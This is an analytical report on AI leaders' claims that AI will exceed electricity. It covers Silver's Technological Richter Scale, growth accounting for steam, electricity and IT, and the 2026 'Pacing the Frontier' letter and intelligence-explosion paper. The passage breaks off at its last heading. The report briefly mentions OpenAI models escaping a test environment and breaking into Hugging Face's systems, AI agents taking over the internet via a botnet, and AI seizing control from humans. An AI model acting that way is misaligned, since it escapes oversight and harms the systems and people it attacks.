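# How much weight to give AI developers' predictions about the impact of AI

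## Who says AI will exceed the internet or electricity, and what do they claim?

Frontier AI means the most capable general artificial intelligence (AI) systems at a given time. A handful of companies train these systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which owns the laboratory Google DeepMind. The heads of these companies have said for years that AI will matter more than almost any earlier invention. They usually compare AI with electricity, fire or the Industrial Revolution, and occasionally with the internet.

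AI developers know their systems better than nearly anyone else, and their companies profit when others believe the systems are important. Both facts affect how seriously to take their predictions. In this report, a developer, or insider, is anyone who works at a company that trains frontier AI systems. Leaders are the developers who founded or run these companies, and staff are all the others. An outsider is anyone who forecasts AI without working at such a company, including academics, economists, policy researchers, trained forecasters and the general public. The famous comparisons to the internet and electricity come from leaders, and staff may or may not share their views.

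### The leaders' statements

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has compared AI with electricity since at least January 2018, when he called it "more profound than electricity or fire" at Davos (*Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google*, World Economic Forum, 2018). He repeated the claim at Davos in 2020 (*Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire*, Bloomberg News, 2020) and on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023 (Fortune, 2023). In a BBC interview in July 2021, he also included the internet, saying that AI was like fire, electricity or the internet, "but I think even more profound" (*Google CEO Sundar Pichai*, Dice, 2021).

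Pichai has made this claim more strongly on some occasions than on others. In 2020 he called AI "one of the most profound things" that people were working on. In the BBC interview, as Gizmodo quoted it, he called AI the most profound technology that humanity "will ever develop", which places it above all future inventions as well as past ones. He did not say when the claim should come true or give a way to measure how profound a technology is.

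Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs DeepMind, has also used several versions. The Press and Journal reported one in which human-level AI would be at least as big as the Industrial Revolution and possibly "more like the advent of electricity or even fire". By August 2025 he was telling The Guardian that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse reported in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (2025). Taken literally, ten times the change in a tenth of the time means a hundred times the average pace, but Hassabis did not specify what would be ten times bigger.

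Crouse applied the phrase to generative AI, which people already use. On the 20VC podcast, Hassabis himself applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and added that the change would unfold "over a decade instead of a century", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, but thought that it still required several major advances, including better memory and long-term planning. On this reading, the change will dwarf the Industrial Revolution if someone builds AGI, and a person could accept that while doubting that AGI is close. Hassabis returned to the theme at Stanford in June 2026, predicting that people would look back in ten years and see that they had been standing in the "foothills of the singularity",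 according to McDowell (2026). The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped to popularise the term "singularity", predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026).

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, focuses on work and the economy. In a January 2025 podcast he said that "eventually, I think the whole economy transforms", and he expected people to find new jobs as they had after earlier technologies (Fortune, 2025). Five months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote of "whole classes of jobs going away" in a world getting richer so quickly that it could consider policies it could never afford before. He also predicted that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, such as people loving their families and swimming in lakes, but will probably be wildly different from any earlier time in other important ways.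 It is hard to imagine a version of the 2030s that would prove both of these predictions wrong.

His tone on employment has varied since then. According to Fortune (2026), he called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer" while warning of a painful adjustment over the next few years. ITPro's *'The jobs picture is likely to be very different than we thought'* reports that he rejected talk of a jobs apocalypse at an Australian bank's conference and admitted he had expected AI to have affected white-collar work more by then.

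The most detailed case comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described what might follow from "powerful AI", his preferred term for something close to AGI. He defined it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at once. His central prediction concerns biology, and he gives an argument for it:

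1. A small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in the field. The gene-editing technique CRISPR is one of his examples.
2. Talent seems to be what limits these discoveries. The same few researchers make many of them, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, and it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a general editing tool.
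3. A very large supply of talent would therefore raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.
4. Ten times the rate, kept up for 5 to 10 years, yields 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress.

Amodei calls the result the "compressed 21st century" and says it might include the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan. He also calls his predictions guesses and says that everything in them could easily be wrong. His argument depends most on the third step. The fact that a few gifted people made the past discoveries is some evidence that talent was scarce, but it does not show that a thousand times more talent would make ten times as many discoveries before laboratories, animals and patients became the limit. Amodei recognizes this difficulty and gives it as his reason for predicting a tenfold speedup rather than a hundred years of progress in one.

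Amodei's later statements are shorter and less conditional. In January 2026 he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, argues that companies should improve their systems more slowly. It also repeats his belief that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". In his 2024 essay, the 5 to 10 years began only once powerful AI existed, and on what he called an aggressive timeline the benefits would arrive 7 to 12 years after he wrote. Both essays therefore point to roughly 2031 to 2036, but the later one presents this as a forecast, without the condition that powerful AI must exist first.

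The most recent statement of this kind is from November 2026, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". He proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve their own successors.

### How the claims differ

Newspapers tend to treat these statements as one claim, but a person can believe some of them and reject others. Saying that AI is like electricity places it among what economists call general-purpose technologies, which much of the economy uses and which prompt further inventions. Hassabis made this claim at Stanford when he called AI "maybe the general purpose technology". The claim that AI will be more than electricity requires far more evidence, because it ranks AI above one of the strongest of these technologies. A related term, transformative AI, means AI that causes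 a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Hassabis's tenfold claim also goes well past that threshold.

Some of the statements are capability forecasts, which predict what AI systems will be able to do, and others are impact forecasts, which predict what AI will change in the economy or society. Altman's June 2025 essay contains both. He expected systems that could work out novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. He dated his impact forecast only to a decade, predicting that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Some statements that sound like forecasts are reports about the present. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If true, this is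 a striking change at software firms, but it doesn't establish what will happen to hospitals or farms.

Because these predictions tend to give dates for capabilities but not for impacts, people can check the claims about capabilities within a few years but may never be able to check the claims about impacts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debate about AI rarely produces forecasts precise enough to be proved false. To collect more precise forecasts, they set up LEAP, a repeated survey of 339 experts.

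### From capability to historic impact

The claim that AI will exceed electricity is really a chain of four claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. **Capability.** AI systems become able to do some specified kind of work.
2. **Adoption.** People and organisations put the systems to use. The spread of a technology into actual use is called diffusion.
3. **Effect.** That use changes what the economy produces and how people live.
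4. **Comparison.** The change is larger than the one that electricity brought.

A technology can fail at any stage, including adoption. In his 2024 essay, Amodei gives the examples of nuclear power and supersonic flight, which both worked but whose impact he thinks was greatly reduced by regulation or misplaced fear. He also lists what might hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed at which cells grow, data that may not exist, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits that change slowly, and the limits set by physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, but he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days.

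Different kinds of evidence bear on AI's capabilities, its adoption and its effects. Murphy and colleagues ask about capability when they ask whether AI will help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems, and about adoption when they ask what share of American working hours AI will assist. Effects are harder to measure. Altman has suggested, as Fortune reported, that gross domestic product (GDP) might plummet in a "forever deflationary world" because AI would make so many things cheap. If he is right, GDP could fall while people became better off.

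The chain can be written as a product of probabilities:

P(AI exceeds electricity) = P(capability) × P(adoption, given capability) × P(effect, given adoption) × P(comparison, given effect)

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener puts the four at 90%, 80%, 70% and 50%, which gives a product of about 25%. If a developer convinces this listener that the capability is certain, the product rises only to 28%, because most of the listener's doubt was about the other three. For a listener who began with 30% for capability and the same figures for the rest, the product would rise from about 8% to 28%. How much a developer's word about capability is worth therefore depends on where the listener's doubts are.

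"Capability" has to mean the same thing throughout the calculation, since a system that could run a factory would change the later probabilities more than one that could only draft letters. The links can also affect one another. Altman's essay describes a loop in which money earned from AI pays for more computing infrastructure, which makes better AI possible. The chain fits claims about economic benefit best, because AI can do harm without anyone adopting it. In September 2026, for example, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

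### Deferring and dismissing

In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the commentator saanyaojha considered whether Amodei was protecting his market position and rejected the idea, seeing him instead as "someone unusually close to the frontier" who felt obliged to describe what was coming. A leader in that position may see results months before the public does, and those results are good evidence about capability. Even if the leader is sincere, they are much weaker evidence about how fast hospitals will buy a system or whether AI's impact will exceed electricity's.

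Forecasting research offers a better test than closeness. Calibration is how well someone's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely will occur. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Murphy and colleagues apply the label to those who finished in the top 2% in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on a public forecasting site. They often start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases. For AI, a natural base rate would be how often technologies with similar promises fulfilled them. No one can work out Pichai's calibration from his remark about fire, because it contains neither a probability nor a date.

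It is also a mistake to dismiss the claim because the speaker has something to sell. Quartz remarked that Amodei's January 2026 essay also reads as a "positioning statement". Anthropic was preparing to offer its shares to the public, as The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and one reaction to the September essay was to call it a marketing ploy. Alberto lists that reaction among several in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* but sets it aside, because a critic can find faults in Amodei's proposal without doubting his motives. Amodei himself wrote in 2024 that AI companies praising their own technology can come across as propagandists.

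A financial motive is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it cannot settle whether a claim is true, because people with shares to sell are sometimes right about what they are selling. The suspicion is also too easy to apply, because it can be used against opposite predictions. A cynic can explain both Altman's promise of abundance and Amodei's warning of catastrophe as advertising, on the grounds that a dangerous product must be a powerful one. The cynic would presumably also find a way to explain a prediction that AI would be only a modest improvement on the search engine.

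## How could anyone tell whether AI had exceeded electricity?

Anyone judging whether AI has exceeded electricity must first choose how to measure impact. One way is to rank technologies by their overall impact on society, which relies on judgement. Another is growth accounting, which economists use to estimate how much a technology added to economic growth. The two methods can give opposite answers, even about past technologies.

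### The Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver, an American statistician and election forecaster, proposed the Technological Richter Scale in his 2024 book *On the Edge*, from which thezvi, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes at length. Silver borrowed two features from the scale for earthquakes. Each level is ten times as powerful as the one below it, and events at each level are about ten times rarer. Levels 1 to 4 run from a passing thought to an invention that somebody pays for. The higher levels are:

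| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A commercial success that matters within its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, the leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Disrupts its own field, with some effects beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of its decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
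| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Begins a new epoch for the planet | AI taking control from humans, other forms of "technological singularity" |

Electricity and the internet are both at Level 8, so AI would clearly exceed both by reaching Level 9. Fire is already at Level 9. When Pichai calls AI "more profound than electricity or fire", his claim about fire is therefore much stronger than his claim about electricity, because AI could far exceed electricity and still fall short of fire.

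Panelists in the LEAP survey divide 100% among the levels that AI might reach by 2040. On average, experts put 35% on Level 9 or above, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the survey, Level 8 is the "technology of the century" and Level 9 the "technology of the millennium". The name for Level 8 suggests one such technology every hundred years, but Silver's own examples include electricity, the automobile and the internet, which all came into use within little more than a century. The reference points for Level 9 also vary. The 2026 report gives agriculture as its example, while Murphy and colleagues gave the printing press and the Industrial Revolution, which was not a single invention.

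The scale is useful for separating claims that are far apart. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as social media and someone who expects it to matter as much as agriculture disagree by more than a factor of ten. The scale is much less useful for close cases. Silver put the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s, but thezvi demoted it to a low 6 at best after it lost badly to several Level 6 inventions in a poll he ran. Electricity also easily beat the internet and the automobile in these polls, although all three share a level. Such disagreements are hard to settle because no instrument measures how much an invention disrupted society, as a seismometer measures an earthquake, and Silver's description doesn't specify what increases tenfold from Level 8 to Level 9.

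Averages on a logarithmic scale can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to end up at Level 7 or Level 9. The average level is 8, but the average impact is about five times that of a Level 8 technology, because Level 9 has ten times the impact of Level 8 and Level 7 has a tenth of it.

### Growth accounting

Economists define total factor productivity (TFP) as the output that an economy gets from a given amount of capital and labour. They cannot observe it directly, so they calculate its growth as a remainder:

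TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

Economists call this remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow. For example, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts reports in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) that British output grew by 2.4% a year between 1831 and 1873. Growth in capital explains 0.9 percentage points of this and growth in labour explains 0.75, which leaves 0.75 for TFP.

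To credit part of an economy's growth to one technology, economists add up three contributions:

1. **Equipment.** Businesses install more capital of the new kind. Its contribution is its growth rate multiplied by the share of national income that it earns.
2. **Production.** The industries that make the equipment, or supply the power, become more efficient.
3. **Spillovers.** The industries that use the technology become more productive by more than the equipment alone would explain, for example because they reorganise their work around it.

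*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) applied this method to electricity in the United States. Between 1899 and 1929, the capital of electric utilities grew by 8.8% a year and earned about 2.4% of national income. This capital therefore contributed 8.8 × 0.024, or about 0.21 percentage points a year, to growth. Electrical equipment in factories, more efficient production and spillovers bring the total to 0.56 points.

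Crafts also produced estimates for steam and adapted figures for information technology from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. Information technology here means computers, software and communications equipment, so it is broader than the internet.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
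| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 (part of the above) | 0.98 |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

The comparison is approximate because the steam figures are contributions to growth in output per worker, while the others are contributions to growth in total output. But information technology seems to have overtaken electricity before 2000. Five years at its late-1990s rate raised output by about 10%, roughly as much as electricity did in the whole of the 1920s.

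Voters in thezvi's poll put electricity far ahead of the internet. They may have been imagining life without electricity, whereas Crafts estimated how much output grew while businesses were installing it, so both answers could be right.

Better statistics also raise the estimates for information technology. American statisticians adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality, and no one has comparable price data for early electrical equipment. Crafts calculates that without this adjustment, the estimated contribution of information technology before 1995 would be roughly equal to that of electricity in 1899–1929. The economist Robert Gordon argued that the boom of the late 1990s had inflated the later figures. But Crafts had no estimate for spillovers from information technology, so its true contribution could be larger.

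The figure for electricity is also uncertain. Without spillovers, its contribution in the 1920s would fall from 0.98 points a year to about 0.3. Crafts took the spillover estimate from Paul David and Gavin Wright, who compared manufacturing industries and found that productivity accelerated more in those that adopted electric motors faster. They credited the motors with 2.4 points a year of TFP growth in manufacturing. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer's *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2015) repeated this kind of comparison with more industries and new productivity estimates, and arrived at 1.26 points. On its figures, electricity explains about a third of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity, compared with nearly half in David's earlier work. Using the lower number in Crafts's calculation would reduce electricity's contribution in the 1920s to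 roughly 0.65 points a year.

AI could exceed electricity without matching the whole "one big wave" of American productivity growth that Gordon describes between 1891 and 1972. He credits that wave to electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and a group of inventions in entertainment and communication. Bakker and colleagues estimate that all of these together produced just under 40% of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941, or about 0.5 of the 1.3 percentage points a year.

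### What a percentage point is worth

These contributions look small because they are annual, and small differences become large over time. If a technology adds x to annual growth for 25 years, output ends up higher by (1 + x)^25 − 1:

| Extra growth per year | Extra output after 25 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | about 2.5% |
| 1 percentage point | about 28% |
| 10 percentage points | about 980% |

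The table ignores ordinary growth. In an economy that was already growing by 2% a year, the last figure would be about 940%.

Electricity's 0.56 points a year compound to about 18% over the three decades to 1929. By this measure, AI would exceed electricity if it added slightly more than that over a similar period, which is much less than the leaders' language suggests. Hassabis's prediction of ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed is far larger. On the figures that Crafts uses, British TFP grew by about 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831, and a hundred times that pace would be 30% a year.

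### Why the gains arrive late

Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) described economists' puzzlement that measured productivity growth had vanished just as a wave of major inventions appeared, and looked for an explanation in the history of the electric dynamo.

Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines about two years later. Yet by 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* By 1929 they supplied about 78% (Devine, 1983).

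Part of the delay came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a central shaft that ran the length of the building. The large gains from electricity came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines to suit the flow of materials and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. Crafts cites figures in which TFP growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% in the 1920s.

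Steam took even longer than electricity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam still supplied no more power to the British economy than water did. Early engines burned a lot of coal. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a steam horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and the price fell to £8 by 1870, after engineers learned to build reliable high-pressure engines. Crafts puts the delay before the main boost to productivity at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity.

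The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which summarises later work by Crafts, lists three causes of such delays: the technology improves gradually, equipment takes time to become cheap, and organisations take time to change. New equipment also adds little to growth while it is a small part of the economy. If it earns 1% of national income, it can grow by 10% a year and still add only 0.1 percentage points to growth.

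The delay seems to be getting shorter. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) expects AI to affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, if the history of information technology is a guide. He judged AI's contribution so far to be modest, but this early, that is weak evidence against the leaders' claim, since anyone who judged electricity by its use in factories in 1900 would have badly underestimated it.

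### What GDP leaves out

GDP mostly counts goods and services at the prices people pay for them. If a free AI system gives a patient advice as good as a doctor's, the patient is better off, but GDP may fall because the patient no longer pays for an appointment. A cheap cure for a cancer could also reduce GDP by replacing years of expensive treatment, and the extra years of life would count only through what the survivors produced and bought. This seriously limits GDP as a test of Amodei's forecasts, which are largely about health. If AI eliminated most cancer and doubled the human lifespan, most people would conclude that it had exceeded electricity, whatever the growth figures were.

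GDP also misses harms. In the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, according to the economic historian Robert Allen, whose work Kishtainy describes. A growth accountant would record power looms as a gain, but Friedrich Engels found hand-loom weavers in Manchester working 18-hour days for collapsing wages after the looms had taken over much of their trade.

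Silver's scale works better here because it ranks technologies by the size of their effects, good or bad. He puts nuclear weapons at Level 9, above electricity, because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. AI that took control from humans would be at Level 10, whatever happened to GDP.

### Who gets the credit, and by when?

One objection to the comparison is that nobody can separate the impact of electricity from the impact of what people later built on it. AI runs on computers, which need electricity. If electricity's impact includes the impact of everything that depends on it, then it includes AI's, and AI can never exceed it.

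Growth accounting avoids this problem by counting only what a technology contributed during a set period, through its own equipment and the industries that used it. But it does not subtract the growth that would have happened without the technology. Without electricity, businesses would have spent some of the money on better steam engines, which would have produced some growth too, so Crafts calls his estimates gross rather than net. Net effects can be small. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if Watt had never invented his engine. A similar calculation for electricity over the whole twentieth century would be mostly guesswork, because it would require imagining a world without refrigerators, radio or computers.

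The objection therefore succeeds against any attempt to compare AI with everything electricity ever made possible. It is much weaker if economists compare the two technologies over periods of similar length and use the same rules for both. Even then, a productivity boom in the 2030s would not be enough to show that AI had caused it. In the 1920s, productivity rose in nearly every branch of American manufacturing while factories were electrifying, but Bakker and colleagues found that electricity accounted for only 28% of TFP growth in manufacturing and that the rest came from many unconnected sources.

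The other objection is that "bigger than electricity" can never be proved wrong if it has no date. After any disappointing decade, a believer can point out that steam took 80 years and ask for more time. The believer can also switch the measure from growth to health if the growth does not appear. To prevent this, whoever makes the prediction has to fix both the measure and the date in advance.

Even a vague term like AGI can be made testable in this way, though people may still dispute the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether more than half of its panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defines AGI as an AI system that people can buy and that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

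### A version of the claim that can fail

Testing the claim about electricity requires a measure, a threshold and a year. Growth accounting can supply the measure if the estimates for AI include spillovers, as those for electricity do. A natural threshold is an extra 1 percentage point of productivity growth a year for a decade, slightly more than Crafts's estimate for electricity in the 1920s. Information technology would have passed this test, because it added about 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2004, according to figures that Bakker and colleagues cite. The claim that AI will also exceed the internet therefore needs a threshold of at least 1.5 points.

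The year for the comparison should come from the leaders' own timetables. Hassabis expects the change to unfold over a decade once AGI exists, and Amodei's dates fall between 2031 and 2036, so the 2030s are a fair period to test. If AI had not exceeded electricity by then, the leaders would have been wrong about the timing, but AI might still exceed it later. If AI's main gains took as long to arrive as electricity's did, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, they would come in the 2060s.

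Because GDP misses so much, a second test should rely on judgement. In 2041, more than half of a panel chosen in advance would have to place AI at Level 9 or above on Silver's scale. A speaker who mainly expects medical progress could choose this test instead, but only before seeing the results.

For a speaker who expects economic growth, the claim becomes: *from 2031 to 2040, AI will add an average of more than 1 percentage point a year to the growth of output in the United States, according to the median of the growth-accounting estimates that economists publish by the end of 2043.*

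## Do the people building frontier AI agree with one another?

In July 2026 Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported that the people who build AI in America were "converging on a chilling consensus" that progress might soon have to slow down. Agreement between rival companies sounds like strong evidence, but its value depends on what they agree about. Four propositions are easy to confuse:

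1. AI will matter greatly.
2. AI will matter more than electricity did.
3. It will do so within about ten years.
4. Current methods, mainly the training of ever larger language models, are enough to get there.

Anyone who believes the third proposition must also believe the first two, so support cannot rise from the first to the third. The fourth is a separate question about how the change would come about. An engineer can expect an upheaval by 2036 and still think it requires an invention nobody has made yet.

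Hardly any developers dispute the first proposition, and even the best-known sceptics among them are trying to build more powerful AI. Their agreement is only weak evidence for the proposition, since few people would spend their careers on a technology they thought unimportant.

### What the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" agreed on

The largest joint statement by developers is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed by the end of its first day, 28 July. The signatories write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They say that nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, but that there is a real risk of AI's abilities growing faster than people can understand or control. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical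 and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now, although CNN's headline was *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some people probably signed because of an incident OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, rather than because of any long-held view about AI's place in history. Two of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

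Amodei signed the letter, along with several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed it as companies. OpenAI said that progress may become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world will need to pace it, according to a statement thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Meta declined to comment when CNN asked, and Google did not immediately reply. Thezvi also noticed that employees of Elon Musk's xAI were conspicuously missing from the signatories.

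The letter is not a forecast of AI's impact. It contains no date, probability or comparison with earlier technologies, and its statement about automating research describes what the companies believe. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 5% could honestly sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 80%. thezvi thinks the letter shows that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow. That is true of some signatories, but a person could sign without expecting acceleration soon or being terrified.

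The signatories' comments differ widely. akrolsmir (2026) reproduces them in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from launch day. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Among their colleagues, Dylan Moore wants the United States to keep its lead, while Micah Carroll thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google warns that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would prefer a planned attempt to an improvised one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reasonably concludes that the signatories do not actually agree with each other.

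The comments give even less support to the second proposition. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, begins a sentence with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". She treats the comparison as something that might be false, and it would only make AI equal to electricity. Will Yager of Anthropic compares AI to splitting the atom. Nuclear weapons are above electricity on Silver's scale, but he is saying that both technologies can bring immense benefit and immense risk, which does not commit him to a ranking.

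### How much a count of signatures can show

The number of signatures kept growing, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324. Interpreting such a number requires knowing how many people the organisers asked and how many refused, but neither figure is public. A list of 1,134 signatures would represent 95% of those asked if the organisers had approached 1,200 employees, but less than 6% if they had approached 20,000. In the second case, the silence of the others would be hard to interpret, because some would disagree with the letter, some would worry about their jobs, and some would never have opened the email.

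Andrew Trask made a rough estimate, which thezvi quotes, of the share of all staff who had signed by the evening of the launch. He counted company names on the letter's website and took the number of employees from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Employees | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
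| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

If these figures are about right, support for the letter at the three companies is between 4% and 100%. The true share for Google is probably lower than the table suggests, because the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while the employee count seems to cover only DeepMind.

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. They may be more worried, but their chief executive had signed, which made it easy for them to do the same, and the letter may have circulated more widely in their offices. The signatories also include a recruiter, a content producer and several people in sales, who don't build AI and may know no more than an attentive outsider about what the next model can do.

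The list shows that concern about the pace of AI extends well beyond the chief executives, but not what a typical employee believes. Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of staff at the frontier companies on any of the four propositions. The nearest substitute is LEAP, which compares industry staff on its panel with other experts. A representative survey would not have to be large. If 400 people chosen at random from Trask's 26,259 all answered an anonymous question, the result would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points, and would be a better measure of staff opinion than a list of 1,300 volunteers.

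### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defends the signatories' worry about automated research in more detail. It defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Four of the 22 authors list an AI company as an affiliation: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Jack Clark and Anton Korinek of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, are also authors.

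In the proposed feedback loop, AI systems do more of the research, which is like hiring a larger and faster workforce, and this workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. But good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, so whether progress accelerates or fades depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the workforce then grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and fades if r is below 1.

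For the case in which AI does all the research, Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, A, as:

dA/dt = c × A^(λ − β + 1)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labour adds to progress, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and r = λ/β. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. With these values, each doubling of quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine of them take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

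This result is fragile, as the paper acknowledges. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r in three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which progress would fade. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew very fast, which may have inflated them. If experiments need more computing power in proportion as models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Training a model can also take three months or more, and nobody knows how far that delay can shrink.

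Chan and colleagues conclude that automating research has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching that level. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and possibly all of it, but they do not estimate the probability of an explosion.

They say that an intelligence explosion could be the most consequential technological development in human history. That would exceed the impact of electricity, but the claim is about what could follow from an event that may not happen. They add that even AI systems far better than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. By putting their names to this, both developers and academics accepted that very capable AI might not have a large impact.

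The paper and the letter should not count as two independent pieces of evidence. Pachocki and Clark signed both. So did Dawn Song, listed as a Berkeley professor in the paper and a vice-president at Meta in the letter, and Ben Bariach, listed under Oxford in one and Microsoft in the other. Another of the paper's authors, Girish Sastry, works at Guidelight, a non-profit that helped to organise the letter. Agreement among people who share colleagues and conversations is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

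A joint text also contains only what every author will accept, and some of them believe much more. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) reports that Clark wrote in May 2026 that there was at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In October he lectured at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund, and in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) he wrote that it was evident that the world was "in the early stages of the singularity". The paper he had co-written a month earlier contains no claim that definite.

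### Disagreement about dates

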